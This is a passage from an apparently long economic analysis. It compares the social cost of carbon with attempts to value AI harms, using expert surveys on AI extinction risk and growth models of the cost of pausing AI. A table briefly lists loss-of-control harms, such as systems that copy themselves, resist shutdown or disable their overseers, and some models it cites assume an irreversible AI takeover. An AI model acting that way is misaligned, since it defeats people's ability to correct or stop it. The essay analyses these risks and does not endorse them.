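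Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, reports that the retracted paper's predicted loss of income after 26 years fell only from 19% to 17% in the revision, with a wider range of uncertainty. Christof Schötz, one of the critics, says this range is still too narrow because the new analysis ignores links between regions whose economies move together. The revised version had not been through peer review when the authors withdrew the original. Outsiders could find the mistake because they could rerun the calculation with one country left out. No estimate of the total harm from AI rests on data that anyone could check in this way.

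The US government has responded to the uncertainty by withdrawing its estimate of the social cost of carbon. Federal agencies had used estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) ended the policy of keeping a uniform estimate. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that the guidance revoked the $190 figure and told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless a statute plainly requires it. Argus Media quotes the stated reason, that the uncertainties are "too great". Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped bring the measure into federal policy, told the reporter Lisa Friedman that "feelings,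 not facts" would now guide decisions.

Leaving out an uncertain harm amounts to valuing it at zero, which none of these estimates supports. When the EPA (2026) announced the repeal of its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards based on it, it claimed savings of over $1.3 trillion. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reports that the agency's main analysis also showed almost $1.5 trillion in costs, excluding climate damage. AI policymakers face a greater temptation to leave out harms, because almost none of the harms from AI have been quantified.

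### Nothing in AI works like a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide is a useful unit because every tonne causes about the same amount of warming. A regulator can add up the tonnes from power stations and cars without asking what people did with the electricity or where they drove.

Legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as their measure for AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today warms the world about as much as one emitted in 1960, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At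 that pace, a level that took 64 units of compute takes one unit four years later.

The amount of use is no better a measure of harm. A million homework questions may do less harm than one conversation that helps someone make a pathogen. Copies of a model don't add up like tonnes of carbon dioxide either, since the first copy to reach a criminal group may do most of the damage and the hundredth almost none. An extra hour of use could also raise or lower the total harm, because a system that finds a security flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the company that needs to fix it.

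AI harms have no common unit, so researchers can't add them into a total and measure what share of it disappears each year. The harms form many separate stocks, such as people who have lost a skill, copies of a dangerous model in circulation, or firms that can no longer work without AI. Researchers could count some of these, and each might fade at its own rate. But to add them together, researchers would first have to decide how many lost skills are as bad as one stolen model, and climate scientists never had to make a decision like that to measure warming.

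### What researchers have measured about AI harms

Incident databases come closest to a continuous record of AI harms. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports from the public, mostly links to news stories, and its editors decide which to include. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

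That rise could mean that AI became more harmful, that more people used it or that journalists took more interest. The databases can't separate these causes because they don't record how often people used AI without trouble. Carbon dioxide readings, by contrast, don't depend on press coverage. The databases also miss whole kinds of harm. A faked video of a politician makes the news, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Companies can keep near misses to themselves. A slow loss of skill in a profession has no date and no single victim, so it may never be counted as an incident. Entries usually describe what happened but seldom how long the damage lasted, so even a complete database of this kind would provide little evidence of how quickly harms decay.

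Experiments avoid the problem of selection. The most careful one on misuse is Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core of the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

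This null result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

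The trial is evidence against claims that chatbots from mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist. It is much weaker evidence about later models or about people with some training, who may be able to use better advice. It also covers only one of the many steps that lead to an epidemic. Estimating a damage function would require knowing how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of them a failed cell culture would stop, and how far the resulting germ would spread.

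Risk modellers try to estimate the steps in such chains. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. In each, the expected harm depends on the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the loss when they succeed. The researchers then estimated how each quantity would change as AI systems score higher on two tests of hacking ability. Some estimates came from human experts and others from language models playing the part of experts, and a computer simulation combined them into a range.

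This is recognisably a damage function, with test scores in place of the temperature used in DICE. It relies even more on judgement, the weakness that Pindyck found in the climate versions. About a sixth of the loss at 3 °C in DICE comes from its modellers' judgement, whereas the effect of AI in the cyberattack models comes almost entirely from the judgement of human or simulated experts. But the method makes people state which step they think AI will change, and by how much, so researchers can test that step. If the experts expect AI to double the number of successful break-ins at a given score, records of break-ins could eventually show that they were wrong.

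### How long each harm would last

These studies deal with the size or likelihood of harm. A few others come closer to measuring persistence, and the best evidence is about lost skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

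Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, did run a randomised experiment, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the loss. The result is relevant to the schools in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, but students took the exam straight after the practice. Neither study followed people for months after taking the AI away, so neither shows whether the doctors would regain their skill or the students would catch up.

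Economists have good pre-AI measurements of how long the effects of job loss last. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) followed American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. In present value, the men lost an average of 1.4 years of their former earnings if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Their earnings were still lower after twenty years. Losing a job to AI might do more lasting damage, because the whole occupation may shrink, or less, if AI also creates demand for other work. Data on ordinary layoffs at least provide a starting point, which most of the other harms in the table lack.

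| Harm | What would make it persist | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Victims die; an engineered germ keeps spreading; attackers keep their methods and their copies of a model | Help to novices in one biology trial; expert estimates for cyberattacks; nothing on duration |
| Job loss | Workers' skills lose their value; firms reorganise and do not rehire | Decades of lower earnings after mass layoffs in general; no long-run figures for AI |
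| Lost skills | People stop practising; schools stop teaching; the last experts retire | Lower performance soon after using AI; nothing on recovery |
| Concentrated power | Those who hold it weaken courts, elections and competitors | Market shares and spending; nothing on how long power gained through AI would last |
| Loss of control | Systems copy themselves, resist shutdown or disable the people who could stop them | Behaviour in tests and in short incidents; no lasting case to measure |

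The possible decay rates for AI harms run from almost 100% a year, for a wrong answer that someone soon corrects, to zero, for human extinction. A single category can include both extremes. Misuse, for example, covers both cloned-voice fraud and a man-made epidemic, but a bank can refund the fraud victim. For carbon dioxide, the disputed decay rates run from almost zero to perhaps 0.25% a year, all below the rate at which Pindyck's answer changes. Nobody knows whether most AI harms decay faster or slower than that rate.

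Estimates of damage from carbon dioxide and from AI both rely on judgement, and differ only in how much. Climate economists have a physical quantity to work with and more than a century of data on weather and output, yet they still disagree several-fold about the damage from a single degree of warming. For the worst outcomes they fall back on judgement, as AI risk modellers do for nearly everything. Rejecting every estimate of AI harm because it relies on judgement would therefore mean rejecting most of the social cost of carbon too. Climate economics is also a limited model of rigour for AI, because its rigour lies mostly in the physics.

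Some of the missing decay rates would not be hard to measure. A hospital could switch off its AI for three months and record whether its doctors' detection rates recover, and a school could repeat the mathematics exam a year later. Such studies would show whether a government could restrict a use of AI late and still get the lost skill back. They would not help with concentrated power or loss of control, because by the time anyone had measured how long those harms persist, it would be too late to act on the result. For those harms, uncertainty about the decay rate favours acting somewhat earlier, as it did in Pindyck's example. How much earlier depends on how likely the permanent outcome is, which no one can measure.

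## Expert estimates of catastrophe and the fat-tail argument

Climate economists and AI researchers both ask experts to guess at harms that nobody can measure before it is too late. In *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), Nordhaus questioned 19 experts, drawn from economics, the other social sciences and the natural sciences, about fixed scenarios such as warming of 3 °C by 2090. Their estimates of the yearly loss in that scenario ran from nothing to 21% of world output. The natural scientists expected losses 20 to 30 times as large as the mainstream economists did.

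Pindyck, who had dismissed damage functions as inventions, later ran a much larger survey. For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he wrote to several thousand people who had published on climate change, and about a thousand answered. He asked how likely climate change was to cut world output by various amounts, including 20% or more, if governments took no new steps. He also asked how far emissions would have to fall to prevent the worst of those losses. He divided the loss by that reduction in emissions and got a social cost of carbon of $200 a tonne or more. Dropping the outliers and keeping only respondents who felt confident at least halved the figure, to between $80 and $100.

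### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, says that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and the group analysed 1,580 of them. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to quartiles reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

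The upper quartile is therefore 25 times the lower, about the same as the gap between natural scientists and economists in 1994. On this crude comparison, AI researchers are no more divided than climate experts were. But Nordhaus told his experts how much warming to assume, while the AI researchers had to guess both what future systems will do and how governments will respond. Some may give a low number because they expect strict regulation, so a low number is poor evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

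When people disagree this much, a few very high answers can raise the average a long way. If half of a group says 1% and half says 25%, the average is 13%, which is 13 times the lower estimate but about half the higher one. The average is still the right figure for calculating an expected loss. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. He put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk suspects that the models repeat what people have written, including published polls. Risk modellers who use language models in place of human experts, as some do for cyberattacks, could therefore lose most of the disagreement among experts.

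Since nine in ten people did not respond, those who fear AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this concern for the 2023 round, to which 15% responded. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the median was not produced by people strongly worried about AI, but weaker evidence that it is right, since some of those who had thought little about the subject could not remember ever having thought about it.

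Other biases are harder to rule out. Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people optimistic about the field's potential. Answers also vary with the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people who came to a talk at Harvard, roughly ten times the 5% that researchers gave on nearly the same question.

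The wording of a question also affects the estimates. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they said 2098. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. AI Impacts tried several versions of the extinction question in 2023, and all had medians of 5% or 10%, but every version asked for a percentage. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the median fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million. People may have no stable number in mind.

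### Forecasters with a record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people whose earlier forecasts had been unusually accurate. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, and the institute rewarded those who persuaded others. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent", which leaves out the superforecasters' estimate.

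The superforecasters' record would be a reason to prefer the lower figure if it carried over to AI, but it didn't on one question that has since been settled. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. This doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control.

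Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on its expert panel's survey of April and May 2026. The survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Such forecasts are useful because events will soon prove some of them wrong. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, because humanity's survival would be consistent with a risk of either 0.38% or 10%.

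Estimates of lesser catastrophes should be easier to check, but people define catastrophe very differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. If business continued as usual, they judged 18 more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%. Asking about both scenarios separates the danger from the response to it, which the AI Impacts question does not do. But a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, was enough to count as a catastrophe. When Nordhaus asked experts about catastrophe in 1994, he meant a loss of a quarter of world income.

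### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance about the worst outcomes is itself a reason to spend more on preventing them. He started with 22 studies of how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles, which together implied about a 5% chance of more than 7 °C. After adding the gases that thawing soils would release, he settled on a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He called these figures crude and said his argument did not depend on them.

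The argument compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption C about two centuries from now, after climate damage. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. With the constant relative risk aversion γ of the earlier models, its value is C^−γ. If γ = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as today if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. Ignoring time discounting, the amount people should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is the probability-weighted average of C^−γ over all possible outcomes.

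If the growth rate of consumption follows a bell curve of known width, extreme losses are so rare that the average is finite. In reality, people must estimate the width from a limited number of studies, and they may have underestimated it. Allowing for that error gives the Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average. If the width is known, the chance of a result more than five widths below the centre is one in 3.5 million. If people estimated the width from ten studies, the chance is about one in 3,700. With a hundred studies, it is about four times the bell curve's figure, but this ratio grows without limit further out in the tail.

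The chance of a loss therefore shrinks slowly as the loss gets worse, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows fast. Suppose the worst case considered falls from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1%. With γ = 2, an extra unit is 100 times as valuable at the lower level. In a fat tail estimated from ten studies, the chance of falling that far is only about 58 times smaller. A further fall to 0.01% makes an extra unit another 100 times as valuable, but the chance only 18 times smaller. Each step adds more to the average value of an extra unit than the last, so the average is infinite. With more studies, this begins at a more extreme loss, but no finite number of studies prevents it.

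Nobody can pay an infinite price, so Weitzman set a floor under consumption, D, below which people die. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If survival is worth λ times a person's consumption, the floor is

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ − 1))

With γ = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as λ rises, however many studies people have done.

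The result matters in practice even when the numbers are finite. A one-in-a-million chance of ending at the floor adds 0.01 to the price if the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If the floor is 0.1%, the same chance adds 1, which equals the entire price when consumption is certain to stay at today's level. The case for insurance against catastrophe can therefore depend on the value of civilisation, which Weitzman admitted is a much vaguer idea than the value of one life.

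### Nordhaus's objection

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under narrow conditions: the tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepts the second condition should give up almost everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of ruin. Societies instead live with a small risk of a large asteroid strike and spend very little on looking for asteroids. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again if there is a limit on how valuable an extra unit can become, or on how bad the outcome can get.

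Weitzman had already answered much of this in his paper. He agreed that it is easy to remove the infinity by imposing a limit, as he had done himself. But the result is then a large number that depends on the limit, and nobody knows what the limit should be. In his view, the only legitimate way around this is solid prior knowledge that total damage cannot exceed some amount. This seems right, and it makes Nordhaus's objection weaker than it first appears, because removing the infinity does not make the cost-benefit analysis reliable.

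Better science can still make the tail thinner in practice. In 2021 the IPCC estimated a 90% probability that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming, so the figures Weitzman started from now look too high.

Society also faces more than one possible catastrophe. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among them, though he thought climate change was more pressing. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because paying to prevent one leaves less money for preventing the rest. A fat-tailed risk, from AI or anything else, therefore does not by itself justify spending to prevent it.

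### How much of the theorem AI needs

Weitzman's premise of deep uncertainty holds for AI at least as well as for the climate. He had 22 studies of a physical quantity, but there is no comparable set of measurements for how bad the worst outcome of AI could be. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The more than a thousand survey answers are not independent observations, since the respondents have read the same arguments and seen the same systems. With so little data, the tail depends almost entirely on people's initial assumptions.

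Many AI researchers, however, think catastrophe is too likely to count as a tail risk. With Weitzman's λ of 100, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth roughly a year's consumption to each person alive. The economist Charles Jones builds a spending model on a similar valuation. Someone who believes the risk is 10% can therefore justify spending large sums with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, provided the spending would reduce the risk. The dismal theorem matters more to people who put the risk far below 1%. It implies that they cannot dismiss the danger because their best guess is small, unless they also have good grounds for thinking the true figure cannot be much higher.

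### Catastrophe on both sides

Weitzman's argument favours cutting emissions because the catastrophic risk comes from emitting, and hardly anyone thinks building wind farms could end civilisation. But some people think forgoing AI could, because humanity would face pandemics, wars and other background risks without its help. Restrictions could also create new dangers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Concentrated power was among the concerns interviewees raised most often, and a body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would hold a great deal of power.

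If both choices have a fat tail, the theorem gives an infinite price for avoiding each, so it cannot rank them. A floor under consumption makes the prices finite but still does not show which choice is better. Suppose a restriction lowers the risk of extinction from AI by 2 percentage points and raises the risk from other causes by 0.5 points. The value of survival multiplies both numbers, so it does not affect which is larger. The comparison depends only on the probabilities, so the argument returns to the expert estimates.

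Defenders of caution reply that the two sides are not equally likely, and the tournament offers some support for this. Its experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of seven or eight, but both groups consider extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Such relative judgements may be more trustworthy than the percentages, though both groups could be making the same mistake.

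They also reply that the two sides are not equally final. Extinction rules out every later choice, whereas a society that delays AI can still build it, and is exposed to the other risks without AI's help only during the delay. The tournament's experts put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, which leaves about 3% for causes other than AI, or roughly 0.4% per decade. Even if AI would have removed all those other risks at once, a ten-year delay would lower the total risk of extinction if it made AI about an eighth less likely to cause it. On the superforecasters' figures, it would have to make AI about a fifth less likely to do so. (Subtracting one median from another is only approximate.)

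Whether ten more years would make AI that much safer depends on what researchers could learn in that time. The reply also applies only to temporary restrictions. A permanent ban would leave humanity exposed to the other risks for good, and a government that used its control of AI to entrench itself could make the resulting loss as permanent as the one the restrictions were meant to prevent.

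## Growth models and forgone benefits: the cost of waiting

A temporary restriction on AI could lower the total risk of extinction, but it would mean lost income and perhaps lost lives. Economists have spent decades studying the cost of cutting carbon emissions, and most of their estimates are a few per cent of output. Estimates of the loss from holding back AI range from almost nothing to nearly all of the world's future income.

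### What it costs to cut emissions

In its 2022 report on mitigation, the IPCC compared scenarios in which governments keep their 2020 policies with scenarios in which they hold warming to 2 °C. World output in 2050 is 1.3 to 2.7% lower in the 2 °C scenarios, and 2.6 to 4.2% lower if governments hold warming to 1.5 °C. Output at least doubles between 2020 and 2050 in all these scenarios, so even a 4.2% loss means reaching the same income about two years later. These figures leave out the climate damage that the policies prevent. The losses are small partly because clean power is a good substitute for coal.

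In models such as DICE, the best carbon price starts out modest and rises steadily. In the version that Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2023, it is about $50 a tonne in 2020 and $125 in 2050, a rise of about 3% a year. This is partly because a tonne does more harm in a warmer world with a larger economy to damage, and partly because the first cuts are cheap. In DICE, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the 2.6th power of the share cut, so halving emissions costs only about a sixth as much as ending them. Clean technology also gets cheaper over time, and money not spent on it today can earn a return elsewhere.

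Starting with low carbon prices is safe in DICE because each tonne of emissions does only slightly more harm than the one before. No single year of low prices can end the world in the model, and many people who worry about AI would reject the equivalent assumption about AI.

### How much AI might add

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) has one of the lowest estimates of how much AI will raise productivity. He starts from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and expects firms to find it profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He estimates that AI will reduce the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity increase of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

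Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a much higher figure in November 2025. It had Claude estimate how much time it saved people in 100,000 conversations, and concluded that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for a decade. A later report allowed for tasks the models fail at, which lowered the figure to about 1 point. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high number, and the conversations don't show how long people spend checking Claude's work afterwards.

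The highest growth estimates assume machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that human labour would then stop limiting growth, because society can build computers and robots much faster than it can raise and train workers. Output could grow as fast as the stock of computing power, which they estimate grows 20 to 30% a year. They assume that energy and other hardware keep up, and they call the alternatives highly speculative. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses 10% a year as his case of very fast growth.

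These estimates differ so much partly because they describe different technologies. Acemoglu and Anthropic look mainly at what systems like today's can do. A pause in building more capable systems would leave most of those gains in place, since firms could keep adopting existing models. The much larger gains that Growiec and Prettner describe would come from systems that don't exist yet, so a pause would delay them.

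### Delay and refusal

People often compare the cost of restricting AI with the cost of cutting emissions without saying how long the restriction lasts. Suppose AI adds a to the yearly growth rate and a restriction costs the world n years of that extra growth. Output is then lower by

1 − e^(−an)

If AI adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, a one-year delay leaves output about 1.8% lower in every later year, which is within the IPCC's range for the economic cost of holding warming to 2 °C. Going without AI for 20 years leaves output about 30% lower, seven times the IPCC's highest figure for the cost of limiting warming.

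| Growth that AI adds each year | Loss after a one-year delay | Loss after a five-year delay | Loss after 20 years without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 1.8 points (Anthropic's first estimate) | 1.8% | 9% | 30% |
| 8 points (10% growth instead of 2%) | 8% | 33% | 80% |
| 18 points (20% growth instead of 2%) | 16% | 59% | 97% |

Opponents of restriction are therefore right that it would cost far more than abatement if it meant a long delay or outright refusal, or if the technology were very powerful, but this isn't true of every pause. On Acemoglu's figure, even 20 years without AI would cost about as much as holding warming to 2 °C.

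The formula assumes that AI permanently raises the growth rate. If AI instead raises productivity once and growth then returns to normal, a country that starts late eventually catches up, though it never recovers the income it missed in the meantime. How much of the lost progress is irreversible therefore depends on whether AI raises the growth rate permanently or productivity only once.

The rows of the table also shouldn't be combined freely with estimates of danger. Jones points out that the benefits and risks are correlated, since an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. Anyone who argues against a pause because it would forgo 20% growth should therefore judge the need for one by the risks of an AI that could produce that growth, not by the weakness of today's chatbots.

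### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by a share g and ends the world with probability δ. Whether another year is worth it depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An average American values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumes about $40,000, so v is about 6. Society should keep running the AI as long as

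g > δ × v

With g at 10% and δ at 1%, society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. v rises with consumption, because people with more to enjoy value staying alive more. The growth required depends on γ, the risk aversion of the earlier models. If γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. If γ = 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, society should not start at all, whatever γ is.

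Jones made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off. In his second model, he replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction and calculates the largest such risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves.

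| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little risk because utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, the utility of a year with consumption c is 7 − 1/c. People today get 6 units and nobody can get more than 7, so unlimited wealth makes a year only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that improvement anyway. The benefit of a lower death rate has no such ceiling, because it is measured in years of life, as is the loss being risked.

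Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a wider set of scenarios. In some, humanity dies out as soon as an AI takes over, and in others the danger builds up unnoticed and strikes later. They treat the takeover as irreversible because AI capabilities would keep growing faster than human ones. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to lower the risk, and might refuse to build such an AI unless the risk was zero. Faster growth outweighs extinction in their model only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a large amount for safety.

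In Jones's models, caution about growth is warranted if γ is 2 or more. But Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning more is a general reason for restraint only if γ is below 1. An advocate of caution therefore can't use both arguments at once.

Jones's cutoffs also concern whether to refuse AI altogether, because his planner chooses between using AI and never using it. He notes that it may be better to wait until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, a coding error had produced the wrong pause lengths, and the best pause is sometimes longer than zero.

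### Paying for safety

Society can also spend money to make AI safer without delaying it. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of its people. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

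How much of that sum to spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, at most half of which spending could remove. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of this removable risk. The removable risk is worth about 60% of a year's output, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. That is several times the cost of climate policy, even though the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the best annual spending to 29.5% of output.

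The result is fragile in one respect, because the best amount to spend falls to zero if the effectiveness of spending, the number of years and the value of the removable risk multiply to less than one. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, but it would be 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective. In ten million simulations that Jones ran with randomly chosen values, the best share averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of the runs. Nobody has measured how much safety a given sum buys, so the figures are better evidence that safety is worth a lot than that anyone knows how to achieve it by spending.

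The same valuation can put a price on delay. Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. If a one-year delay lowers income by 1.8% for the next 40 years, it costs each person 0.72 years of consumption. It is then worth having if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose AI would also have halved the death rate at once. About 170,000 people die each day, or 0.75% of humanity each year, so the delay would cost the lives of nearly another 0.4%. A one-year pause would then have to lower the risk by about 0.8 points, for example from 10% to 9.2%. (The true threshold is probably a little lower, since most of those who die are old and have fewer years to lose.)

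### Growing out of danger

All these models treat life without advanced AI as fairly safe, apart from ordinary deaths. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead consider a world that already has dangerous technology. It may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to more consumption and pay for more protection, so the yearly risk first rises and then falls.

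Faster growth can make humanity safer if becoming richer lets society remove a risk sooner. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year until society is rich enough to remove it. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If growth is twice as fast and it takes 25 years, the total is 4.9%. A society that stops growing to stay safe faces the same 0.2% risk every year that it doesn't grow.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument for faster growth works when the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology, as with nuclear arsenals, but not when it comes from the step to the next level. If each new generation of AI carries its own risk of disaster, going through the same generations faster gives the same total risk, or a higher one if haste makes each step more dangerous. The risk of losing control of a new system is of this second kind. The danger from criminals with copies of existing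 models is more like that from nuclear arsenals, and better defences might end it sooner. The argument also depends on society spending its new wealth on safety, which a planner in a model always does.

### Bostrom's optimal delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely, has more recently calculated the best delay for the people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would therefore raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below

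1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

This is again a test of refusal. Bostrom's more useful model lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk removed in a year is greater than the extra chance of dying in that year because rejuvenation has not arrived. Rearranging his formula gives the level of risk at which to launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

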